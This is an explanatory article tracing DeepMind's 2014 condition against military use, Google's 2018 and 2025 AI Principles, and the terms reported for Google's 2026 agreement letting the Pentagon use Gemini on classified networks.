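# DeepMind's 2014 condition against military use, and what became of it at Google

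## What did DeepMind's founders ask of Google in 2014, and who could enforce it?

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it as DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. The founders reportedly made the sale conditional on a promise that their technology would not be used for military purposes. In 2018 Google published its own AI rules, which banned work on weapons. It dropped that ban in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini AI models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

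The 2014 condition is the broadest of these restraints and the worst documented. Google and DeepMind have never published the agreement. Outsiders know about it only from remarks by Hassabis and from reporters who spoke to people close to the deal, and the accounts do not quite match.

### Why DeepMind sold

DeepMind's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program able to do any intellectual task a person can. It did not need a buyer to survive. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 article in the magazine 1843, the company had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Google could offer far more money, as well as computing power. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind both and still let it run as a separate entity. Press reports of the price range from $400 million to $650 million;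 Hodson gives $600 million.

DeepMind's founders could choose among buyers. Facebook offered more than Google, according to *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. *Book review*, a discussion of the biography on the forum LessWrong, says Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, already an investor, also tried to buy the company. The Times of India's *When Mustafa Suleyman used his ‘poker experience’ to negotiate price* recounts another episode from the biography, in which Suleyman and Hassabis at first avoided discussing money with Google because they feared looking as if they meant to cash out and leave. They asked instead about research budgets and safety, which sellers of companies rarely bring up. Sellers with other bidders can get unusual terms, so it is quite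 plausible that Google conceded an ethics board and a ban on military use.

### What Google promised

The ethics board became public first, when the technology news site The Information reported on it in January 2014. A LessWrong commenter copied out the key sentence in a thread called *has someone had a polite word with them*. It said DeepMind had "pushed for" the board, which "will devise rules for how Google can and can't use the technology". This described a procedure but named no forbidden use, so readers had to guess what the rules would cover. One commenter expected them to cover privacy and the everyday hazards of connecting a learning program to a robot or a car.

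The military term became public a year later, when Hassabis described it in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, published in the online magazine Backchannel in January 2015. He said that "no technology coming out of" DeepMind would go to military or intelligence use, and that this was one of the terms of the acquisition, separate from the ethics board. No better evidence for the condition has come out since. Hassabis had helped negotiate the deal and was speaking on the record within a year of it, when neither side had any obvious reason to misdescribe it.

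Later accounts word the condition differently. In 2018, while DeepMind employees were protesting against a Google contract with the Pentagon, *The New York Times* reported in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* that the acquisition agreement itself ruled out any use of DeepMind technology for "military or surveillance purposes". The article did not say who had told its reporters this or whether they had seen the agreement. In August 2024, TIME used the same phrase but called the condition a promise that the laboratory's leaders had extracted from Google.

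Eight months later, the same TIME reporter changed the wording again. Perrigo's (2025) introduction to an interview with Hassabis, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, describes a pledge against "military or weapons purposes". Perrigo's question to Hassabis refers instead to a signed contract, and mentions only "military purposes". Asked whether he had compromised, Hassabis answered, "No, I don't think so," and went on to talk about how much more dangerous the world had become. He didn't dispute the premise about the contract. This gives it some support, but not much, because people often leave premises unchallenged in interviews and TIME had condensed the conversation.

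Even Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over the 2026 Pentagon deal, cited Hassabis for the terms of the acquisition agreement when he described it in an essay for Transformer. The public record therefore consists of one founder's statement and a handful of paraphrases, some of which may derive from that statement.

The choice of noun matters in borderline cases. Police who run face recognition on a crowd are carrying out surveillance, even though no soldiers or spies are involved. An intelligence agency that summarises foreign newspapers is doing intelligence work without watching anybody. A ban on "weapons" alone would cover a private arms manufacturer but still let a defence ministry use the technology for payroll. Outsiders cannot tell which of these cases the contract covered. But all the versions include the word "military", which on any ordinary reading covers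 a contract with the Pentagon, so the disagreement over the other words matters less for judging what Google did later.

### A contract nobody can read

The larger unknowns are how long the promise was meant to last and what would happen if Google broke it. *The New York Times* and TIME both wrote "never", but that may be a reporter's interpretation. The founders' other terms had time limits. Hodson found that in 2019 they were approaching their earn-out, the date from which they could leave with their full payment from the sale, and that Alphabet had apparently pushed it back by two years. It is unknown whether the military condition had a time limit too, or what remedy, if any, the lawyers wrote in. What Hassabis told Levy is compatible with a right to buy the company back, a financial penalty or a mere statement of intent.

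Who could enforce the promise depends on whom Google made it to. A contract binds its parties, who can usually change it if they all agree. Google became DeepMind's sole shareholder in 2014, and a sole shareholder ordinarily chooses the directors who decide whether a company sues. If Google made its promise to DeepMind as a company, it therefore controlled both sides of the agreement. If it made the promise to the founders and the other sellers, they may have kept a right to sue. But the founders would have been suing their own employer, which would have been awkward, and their claim to damages would have been weak because the breach cost them no money. Employees and the general public would normally have no standing to sue.

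Suleyman announced in December 2019 that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google. Hassabis ran the laboratory until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026). He is the only founder who has described the condition on the record, and he is a senior officer of the company that made the promise.

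### The ethics board

The ethics board was the obvious candidate to enforce the condition from day to day. The fullest account of its powers is Hodson's, which rests largely on one anonymous person familiar with the transaction. This person said that the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, and that senior barristers in London drafted it. According to the source, the agreement gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, so Google could not take it over unilaterally. The source insisted that this legal protection was solid, not cosmetic. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about any of this.

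If the source was right, the agreement gave the board strong powers over a technology that did not exist. Hodson does not report that the board had any power over the ordinary software DeepMind was already making, which is what a defence ministry would have wanted to buy. Hassabis had also told Levy that the military term was separate from the board. It is quite possible that the founders obtained both a ban on military use and a board with strong powers, but that no one had the power to enforce the ban.

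The board barely functioned in any case. Hassabis was still assembling it months after the sale, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. He later told an interviewer that philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople sat on it, and that their names would probably come out "shortly". Five years after the sale, Google and DeepMind had still not released the names, so employees or journalists who thought Google was straying from the 2014 terms had no named person to take the matter to. The board met only once, in 2015. TIME reports that Google's AI Principles, its company-wide rules of 2018, soon took the board's place. By 2019, when Hodson's source praised the board's legal powers, it had probably not met for about four years.

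DeepMind had a second oversight panel, whose members were public, and its history shows how one such body fared when Google reorganised. In 2016 Suleyman set up a health division that worked with British hospitals, and an Independent Review Panel to oversee it. He promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. One panel member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017, and people familiar with his departure told Hodson that he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, disagreed, and called its governance "more radical" than Bracken had expected. In November 2018 Google absorbed the division into its new Google Health business, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that Google could not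 use the data for other products. Google may well have kept to those terms, but within three years the promise had come to depend on Google's handling of the data instead of DeepMind's, and the panel had no power to stop the change.

### The talks over independence

The founders evidently did not think the 2014 terms protected them well enough, because they spent years asking for more. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report on their negotiations with Alphabet. DeepMind's leaders had proposed a partial spin-out and a move to a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on.

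Either proposal might have fixed the weakness in the 2014 condition. With outside shareholders, or trustees who owed a duty to a stated mission, DeepMind would have had people in charge whom Google could not simply replace and who could have held Google to its contract. The review board that DeepMind got instead consisted largely of Google employees, who were judging their own employer's conduct. Money probably also affected the outcome, because DeepMind depended on its owner for nearly everything and had little to threaten it with except the departure of its staff. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, by Hodson's figures, and its income that year included £54 million billed to other Alphabet companies.

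### After the merger with Google Brain

Two years later, in April 2023, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, and DeepMind was no longer the separate entity that Hassabis had negotiated for. Google said it aimed to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*). It was trying to catch up with rivals such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini, which Google puts into its own products and sells to other organisations through its cloud computing business, Google Cloud.

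Before DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023, "DeepMind technology" meant, at least roughly, whatever the people at DeepMind had made. A very strict reader could have asked whether the condition covered an army's files stored in Google's data centres, which DeepMind's algorithms had helped to cool since about 2016, but a sensible person could still have drawn a line. After the merger that became much harder. Google Brain had always been part of Google, and no similar condition is known to have covered its work, which now went into the same models as DeepMind's. If the 2014 condition covered those shared models, it applied to Google's most important AI product, Gemini, and Google could not have sold it to any defence ministry. If the condition covered only what DeepMind had made before the merger, it protected a stock of older work that mattered less every year. Nothing in the public versions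 of the promise shows which reading is correct. The founders had been bargaining over a research company with hardly any products, and they may not have foreseen the problem.

Google acted as if the broad reading did not apply. TIME found that by August 2024, Google Cloud was selling software with DeepMind's technology built in to governments and militaries, including Israel's defence ministry. One DeepMind employee told the magazine, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more." Several Google workers also said that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of what government customers do on its cloud. Even a board with full powers would therefore have had trouble detecting a breach.

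Nearly 200 employees, about 5 per cent of the laboratory, had protested in a letter that May. They wanted DeepMind's leaders to cut off military users and create a new body to prevent military use of the technology, a job the old ethics board might have done. In the passages TIME quoted, they based their case on DeepMind's mission statement and the AI Principles, which are public, and did not cite the contract, which few people have seen.

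Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms of service. This was narrower than Hassabis's 2015 statement, which was about where DeepMind's technology would end up, whoever was using it. Her assurance covered only what DeepMind itself would build and run, not an army's own use of Gemini rented from Google Cloud.

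## What did Google's AI Principles forbid, and what changed in 2025?

Ibrahim's assurance to DeepMind's staff in 2024 closely matched the AI Principles, which Google had adopted in 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon contract.

### Project Maven

In April 2017 the US deputy defence secretary set up a team, Project Maven, to bring machine learning into military intelligence quickly. The founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), made drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State the team's first priority. The Pentagon wanted software that would find and classify objects in the footage and alert an analyst to them.

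Google won a Maven contract that September. According to The Intercept (2018), it worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, to hide its role. The Intercept and Gizmodo exposed the deal in March 2018. Google's executives played the work down as a $9 million contract, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

In a statement quoted by Global News, Google said its technology was for "non-offensive uses only". The Intercept described the technology's purpose as better targeting of bombing strikes. Both descriptions could be true, because software that draws a box around a truck doesn't itself injure anyone, but an officer may use the truck's location to decide what to bomb.

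More than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). They asked him to cancel Maven and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. Nearly a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told her staff that Google would finish the contract in March 2019 and not renew it.

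The employees had more or less won their first demand. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recalls that the episode made Google wary of defence projects in general. The employees got much less on their second demand. Google did not promise to stay out of other military AI work, and the rules it published six days later allowed plenty of it.

### The four exclusions of 2018

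The AI Principles of 7 June 2018 began with seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. They then listed four kinds of application for which Google said it would not "design or deploy" AI.

Although the first item was on Google's list of things it would not do, it was a test that weighed benefits against risks. It covered technology likely to cause "overall harm", and the word "overall" allows some harm if enough good comes with it. Google added that where there was a material risk, it would go ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".

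The second, the weapons exclusion, covered weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. Google attached no balancing test, so weapons were excluded however good the cause. The words "principal" and "directly" make the exclusion hard to apply to other technology. It plainly covers missile guidance software, but not a general image-recognition model, because most customers use the model for something harmless. Google may have added "implementation" to cover ordinary tools put to mainly violent use, but the wording leaves unclear whether to judge a tool by how all its customers use it or by how one army does.

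The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons* judged that the new rules would in theory have permitted Maven, since Google called the project non-offensive. A Google representative told the site that the company would probably have stayed out anyway because the work was too close for comfort.

Third, Google ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* records an objection from Peter Asaro, who had organised an academics' letter against Maven, that states disagree about what the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance are. The exclusion therefore did not cover surveillance on which states had accepted no norm. The fourth exclusion covered technologies "whose purpose contravenes" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Because this depended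 on a technology's purpose, it did not clearly cover a product with a lawful purpose that a customer used unlawfully.

Google also said it would keep doing military work in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would "actively look for more". That same day, Greene (2018) added productivity tools to the list in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* and conceded that Google could not control every downstream use of its technology.

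The AI Principles covered all of Google, not only DeepMind, but they ruled out far less than the 2014 condition had. Google had also not made the promise to any particular party, so it could change the principles without anyone else's consent. By April 2024 it had added a warning under the four exclusions that "this list may evolve". But the principles were public, so any employee or reporter could compare them with what the company was selling.

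### The pledge on autonomous weapons

Six weeks after Google published the AI Principles, DeepMind signed the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Signatories promise not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They also promise not to "support" anyone else who does. The institute's announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), lists DeepMind among the organisations that signed and Hassabis among the individuals. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018) reports that Legg and Suleyman signed too. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against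 killer robots* (2018) also names Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, as a signatory.

The pledge covers a narrow class of weapons. Conn's announcement excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons, so the pledge would not have ruled out Maven. But the signatories promised more about that class than Google had promised about weapons in general. Google's promise covered only what it would design or deploy itself. A promise not to "support" the use of a weapon arguably also rules out selling a part for it. The pledge does not provide for monitoring or penalties.

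### Did the rule bind Google while it stood?

The best evidence that the AI Principles affected Google's decisions comes from October 2018, when Google stopped competing for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles, and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race* reports that Google also objected to the Pentagon's insistence on a single supplier, and would have bid for parts of the work if there had been several. Competitors thought Amazon had an advantage. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, found it unclear why Google had waited until four days before the deadline to withdraw.

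A cynic would say that Google gave up a contract it was unlikely to win and took the moral credit. In Google's defence, a sole supplier would have had to run whatever the Pentagon put on the system, including weapons programmes, whereas one of several suppliers could choose its share. The ethical and commercial objections therefore partly overlapped. Google was still willing to work for the Pentagon. Edwards (2018) quotes a Google executive, Aileen Black, as saying that week that the company was "heavily pursuing" contracts open to several cloud suppliers. In 2024, TIME reported that the US military was a Google Cloud customer.

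Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021 to supply cloud computing and AI to Israel's government, was a harder test of the principles. Google has said that the work is not directed at "military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". But KQED pointed out that the Israeli agency in charge lists the defence ministry and the army among its partners in the project. TIME obtained a draft contract from March 2024 in which Google billed the defence ministry more than $1 million for consulting, to help "multiple units" use automation tools. The draft was unsigned, though a Google employee had noted on it that the signatures would be completed offline. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) identified arms makers as users too.

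None of this proves a breach, because the weapons exclusion never barred Google from having an army as a customer. Google's acceptable use policy for its cloud is stricter as written. It forbids using the products for "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury", a condition that an army at war could hardly meet. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reported that Google's general terms of service did not cover Nimbus. Google maintains that its terms and its use policy do govern the contract, and repeated this in a statement printed in Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* (2025). If The Intercept's documents are right, the terms Ibrahim used to reassure her staff did not bind the customer in the news reports the staff had cited.

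The DeepMind employees who protested in May 2024 claimed more than the AI Principles supported. They wrote that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" went against the principles, although Google had said in 2018 that it would look for more military work. They had a stronger case when they observed that Google's statement about Nimbus did not deny that its technology enabled violence or unlawful surveillance. One signatory told TIME that the statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". The employees also asked Google to investigate whether armies and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, which seems a modest request under any reading of the principles. Three months later, according to four people with knowledge of the matter, Google had met none of their demands.

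The most detailed allegation of a breach became public only after Google had dropped the rule. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that a former employee filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. According to documents attached to the complaint, someone with an Israeli army email address asked Google Cloud's support staff in July 2024 for help getting Gemini to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The customer's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the whistleblower calls an army contractor. Google's staff offered suggestions and ran internal tests, and the customer later said that the problem had resolved itself. The whistleblower argues that Google misled investors by contradicting AI policies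 it had included in federal filings, an argument that could not have been based on the unpublished 2014 agreement.

Google denied any breach. It said that its staff had given standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The Post found that Google charged nothing for the first 1,000 minutes of tracking objects in video, then 15 cents a minute. At that rate $200 would buy nearly 40 hours of footage, though the price of using Gemini may differ. One support request is weak evidence of weapons work, and a complaint to the regulator does not by itself lead to an investigation. Still, Google pointed to the size of the account and did not argue that finding soldiers in drone footage was a permitted use, which would have been awkward after what it had said about Maven.

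The whistleblower also called Google's internal ethics review "robust" and said many of their own projects had gone through it. This is decent evidence that the AI Principles affected ordinary work inside the company, since it comes from someone accusing Google. The principles seem to have had much less effect on what customers did with AI they rented.

### The rewrite of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the 2018 text with three broad commitments, to "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress". Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, and the new *AI Principles* do not mention weapons, surveillance or the military. It also removed the examples of permitted military work, which were no longer needed without a ban.

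The 2025 principles keep the balancing test almost word for word. In 2018 Google said it would proceed where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides"; now they must "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Google used to refuse technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Now it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with those standards, as well as with "user goals" and "social responsibility". A company can keep that promise by having a review process, almost regardless of what the reviewers decide. ConductAtlas found the same wording still in place in September 2026.

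Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, gave the reasons in *Responsible AI*, a post Google published that day. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology used by billions of people, and that the G7 group of rich democracies and the International Organization for Standardization, among others, had published common frameworks for AI. They also wrote that there was now a "global competition" for leadership in AI, and that they believed democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

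They also said Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, a firmer commitment than the one in the AI Principles. They did not mention weapons or tell readers that Google had removed the list.

### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Hassabis defended the decision in two interviews. In the first, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, he said there were now "tons of models available", Chinese and Western, open and proprietary, and that much of the technology had become a commodity. One company's refusal could keep capable AI from an army when only a few companies had it, but a refusal achieves much less once the army can download a model nearly as good.

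His second argument, which he made to Perrigo in April 2025, was that people could no longer assume democratic values would win. He said Google was among the best in the world at defending against cyberattacks and biological threats, so it had something like a "moral duty" to help. One could add that a country resisting an invasion needs weapons, and that a flat ban treats its army the same as the invader's.

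He also told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

The 2018 text supports Hassabis. It already included the balancing test, even within the first exclusion. Google also said in 2018 that it would consider whether a technology was "unique or more generally available", and whether it was providing general-purpose tools or custom work. Hassabis's distinction between commodity models and bespoke projects therefore predates the 2025 change.

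Under the weapons exclusion, an employee who came across a weapons project could object that Google had promised not to do it. Now that Google weighs each case instead, the same employee has to show that managers overestimated the benefits, probably without seeing the information they relied on. Google also gets paid for the projects it approves. It interpreted the old exclusions too, but they left it less room to reach the answer it wanted.

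Hassabis's reasons also do little to explain the deletion. Google could have done everything he described with the four exclusions in place, because it had named cybersecurity in 2018 as military work it would continue, and none of the exclusions prohibited defending people against biological attack. The commodity argument supports selling armies the same models Google sells everyone else, which it was already doing, but it doesn't justify custom weapons work, which the weapons exclusion most clearly ruled out.

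So "nothing's changed" is true of the general test Google applies and may be true of Hassabis's intentions, but it is not true of Google's commitments. Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent" were the same as before, which outsiders can't check. In January 2025 Google had a public promise not to build weapons, and a month later it did not. If Google had been certain it would keep refusing such work, it could have kept the promise without giving anything up, so it most likely wanted the option to do that work.

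At least one employee, an AI engineer, treated the deletion as a broken promise. The engineer emailed colleagues about it, urged them to unionise, and left flyers around Google DeepMind's London offices about the company's work for Israel. The engineer has since brought a claim for unfair dismissal, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google DeepMind disputes the account.

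Hassabis told Axios that he still did not think the world should have autonomous weapons, though "some countries are building them". The 2018 pledge was never part of the AI Principles, so the rewrite did not cancel DeepMind's signature on it.

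## What may the Pentagon now do with Google's AI?

Google's April 2026 agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose on classified networks. The two sides reportedly agreed that mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human control would be improper uses, but Google apparently kept no power to prevent either. Neither side has published the contract, so outsiders know its wording only from press reports, most of which rely on a story in The Information that cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, said it could not verify the terms.

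### From prototypes to classified networks

In July 2025, five months after Google dropped the weapons exclusion, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to Google, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025).

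*Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (2025), by Kelly, a Google vice-president, is mainly about cloud computing and AI agents. The contract papers are more specific. They became public in September 2026, heavily redacted, after a freedom of information lawsuit described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on using AI responsibly. The Pentagon hoped the work would improve the companies' models in areas such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

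In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work that ran on Gemini. In March 2026 Google added AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps, and made them available to the department's roughly three million personnel (The Next Web, *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*). By May, 1.3 million people had used the system, according to the Pentagon. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives 1.5 million daily users by mid-June, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's total unless use grew very fast. Grok and ChatGPT joined the site at the end of August, ending Google's head start (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

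Google signed the classified agreement at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it had amended its contract with the Pentagon. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, and it added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The final list in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names Google, Oracle, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI.

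That press release confirms that Google's AI is going onto classified networks for "lawful operational use" but doesn't mention any limits. Congress had apparently learned no more by 6 July, when Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary for the full text of all eight agreements. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for Google's classified-network papers.

### What the contract reportedly allows

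Under the phrase "any lawful government purpose", the law is the only firm limit on how the Pentagon uses Google's AI. Warren points out that no US law bans lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon wrote the directive and can change it. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies may buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance without breaking the law.

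The government's own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful, often in secret. Turner (2026) notes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the Pentagon had insisted some strikes were legal, though independent experts regarded them as possible war crimes.

The contract reportedly includes a statement that the Pentagon "should not" use the AI for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, which here includes choosing targets, without "appropriate human oversight and control". Experts told Nolan that this statement is not enforceable against the Pentagon. Lawyers normally use "shall not" to forbid something, whereas "should not" reads as advice. The contract as reported also does not define "appropriate". It is unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons or would also allow domestic mass surveillance under human supervision. The statement does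 not cover surveillance of foreigners.

The statement may still have some value, since Google could point to what the Pentagon had agreed if evidence of such a use came out. But Google would have to find out first, and it could not then order the Pentagon to stop, because the agreement reportedly gives it no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. That term is quite reasonable on its own, as few people would want a software company to overrule a commander in battle. A supplier can give up that power and still forbid certain uses in advance, as ordinary software licences do. Google seems to have given up the veto without getting a binding prohibition in return.

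The remaining term reportedly requires Google to help adjust the model's safeguards when the government asks. These include training that makes the model refuse some requests and filters that block others. There are good reasons to adjust them, since a filter designed for the public might stop an analyst from summarising a message about a bomb. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would also have to remove any safeguard that kept the government from doing something lawful. This may be the most important concession in the contract, because refusals built into Gemini could have worked without anyone at Google watching.

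OpenAI's reported terms look somewhat stricter than Google's. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

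That evidence is thin because it compares a leak about Google's contract with only the parts of OpenAI's contract that OpenAI chose to publish. Bullock warned that the unpublished parts might undermine OpenAI's assurances. The Intercept later found a section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amended contract and none in Google's papers, but the government had blacked out the whole section, and Google's papers did not include its classified amendment. Google's terms are probably more permissive, but how much more is unknown.

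### The defence of API access

Google's spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Google also defends how it supplies Gemini. In a statement that Turner describes as a common reassurance from management, it called providing API access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms "a responsible approach". An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive the answers. Google argues that it sells the Pentagon the same general-purpose model it sells everyone else and is not building weapons.

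This fits the distinction between general and custom work that Google drew in 2018. It also suggests more supervision than Google probably has. An ordinary API customer sends requests to the supplier's computers, where the supplier can scan them for abuse. Turner guesses that for secret work Google instead installs servers inside a military data centre with no connection back to Google. Kelly's 2025 announcement makes this plausible, because it advertised an "air-gapped" version of Google's cloud, cut off from outside networks, that the government had cleared for secret data. Google would not see the questions or the answers in that arrangement.

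Google's relationship with the Pentagon is also closer than "API access" implies. Under the 2025 contract, Google was to receive briefings on military missions and give advice on strategy. Most customers of a commercial API don't brief the provider on their operations or get strategic advice from it.

### The drone contest Google left

Google did withdraw from one military project in this period. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. The software would turn a spoken word such as "left" into instructions for the aircraft. On 11 February 2026, Google told the government that it was withdrawing, officially because it lacked the resources. Records seen by Bloomberg and described by The Next Web show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The story came out on 28 April, the day after Google signed the classified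 agreement.

Google could have had both reasons, and the records as reported don't show which was decisive. Still, this is the best evidence that Google's reviewers could stop a weapons project a year after the company deleted its ban. It counts against the view that the 2025 AI Principles permit anything profitable. Turner, who is otherwise scathing about Google, accepts that the review can constrain some projects.

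In this case the reviewers knew exactly what the product was for, because the contest's organisers had told them. But an officer who uses Gemini on a classified network doesn't have to tell Google anything. Google also officially blamed a lack of resources, so it made no public commitment to stay out of the next such contest.

### Two uses under four texts

Gemini will probably not fly drones soon. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models like it are too slow and too large to run on a drone. Desk work is a more realistic test case. An officer might give Gemini drone footage and informants' reports, ask it to choose ten buildings to bomb, and check the list before approving it. An analyst might give it 50,000 intercepted phone messages and ask for a summary.

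| Text | Choosing targets for a strike | Summarising intercepted messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 condition | No, if the condition covers Gemini | No, if the condition covers Gemini |
| 2018 AI Principles | No for a purpose-built tool; unclear for ordinary Gemini | Yes, unless the surveillance violates accepted norms |
| 2025 AI Principles | Yes, if Google thinks the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Yes, on the same test |
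| 2026 contract | Yes, if lawful; a human "should" have oversight | Yes, if lawful; it "should not" be domestic mass surveillance |

The 2014 condition is the easiest to apply. Both users work for the military, so the condition rules out both uses, unless the merger with Google Brain means it doesn't cover Gemini.

The weapons exclusion in the 2018 principles would rule out a version of Gemini that Google had adapted to pick targets, but it is unclear whether it would cover ordinary Gemini. Google would most likely have refused anyway, since it was uncomfortable even with Maven. The intercepted messages are an easier case, because states have always read their enemies' messages and it is difficult to name an accepted norm against it, though recording a whole population's calls might violate one.

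The 2025 principles don't rule out either use. Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against risks without knowing what the Pentagon will use Gemini for. In practice, Google could only weigh the agreement as a whole, before signing it.

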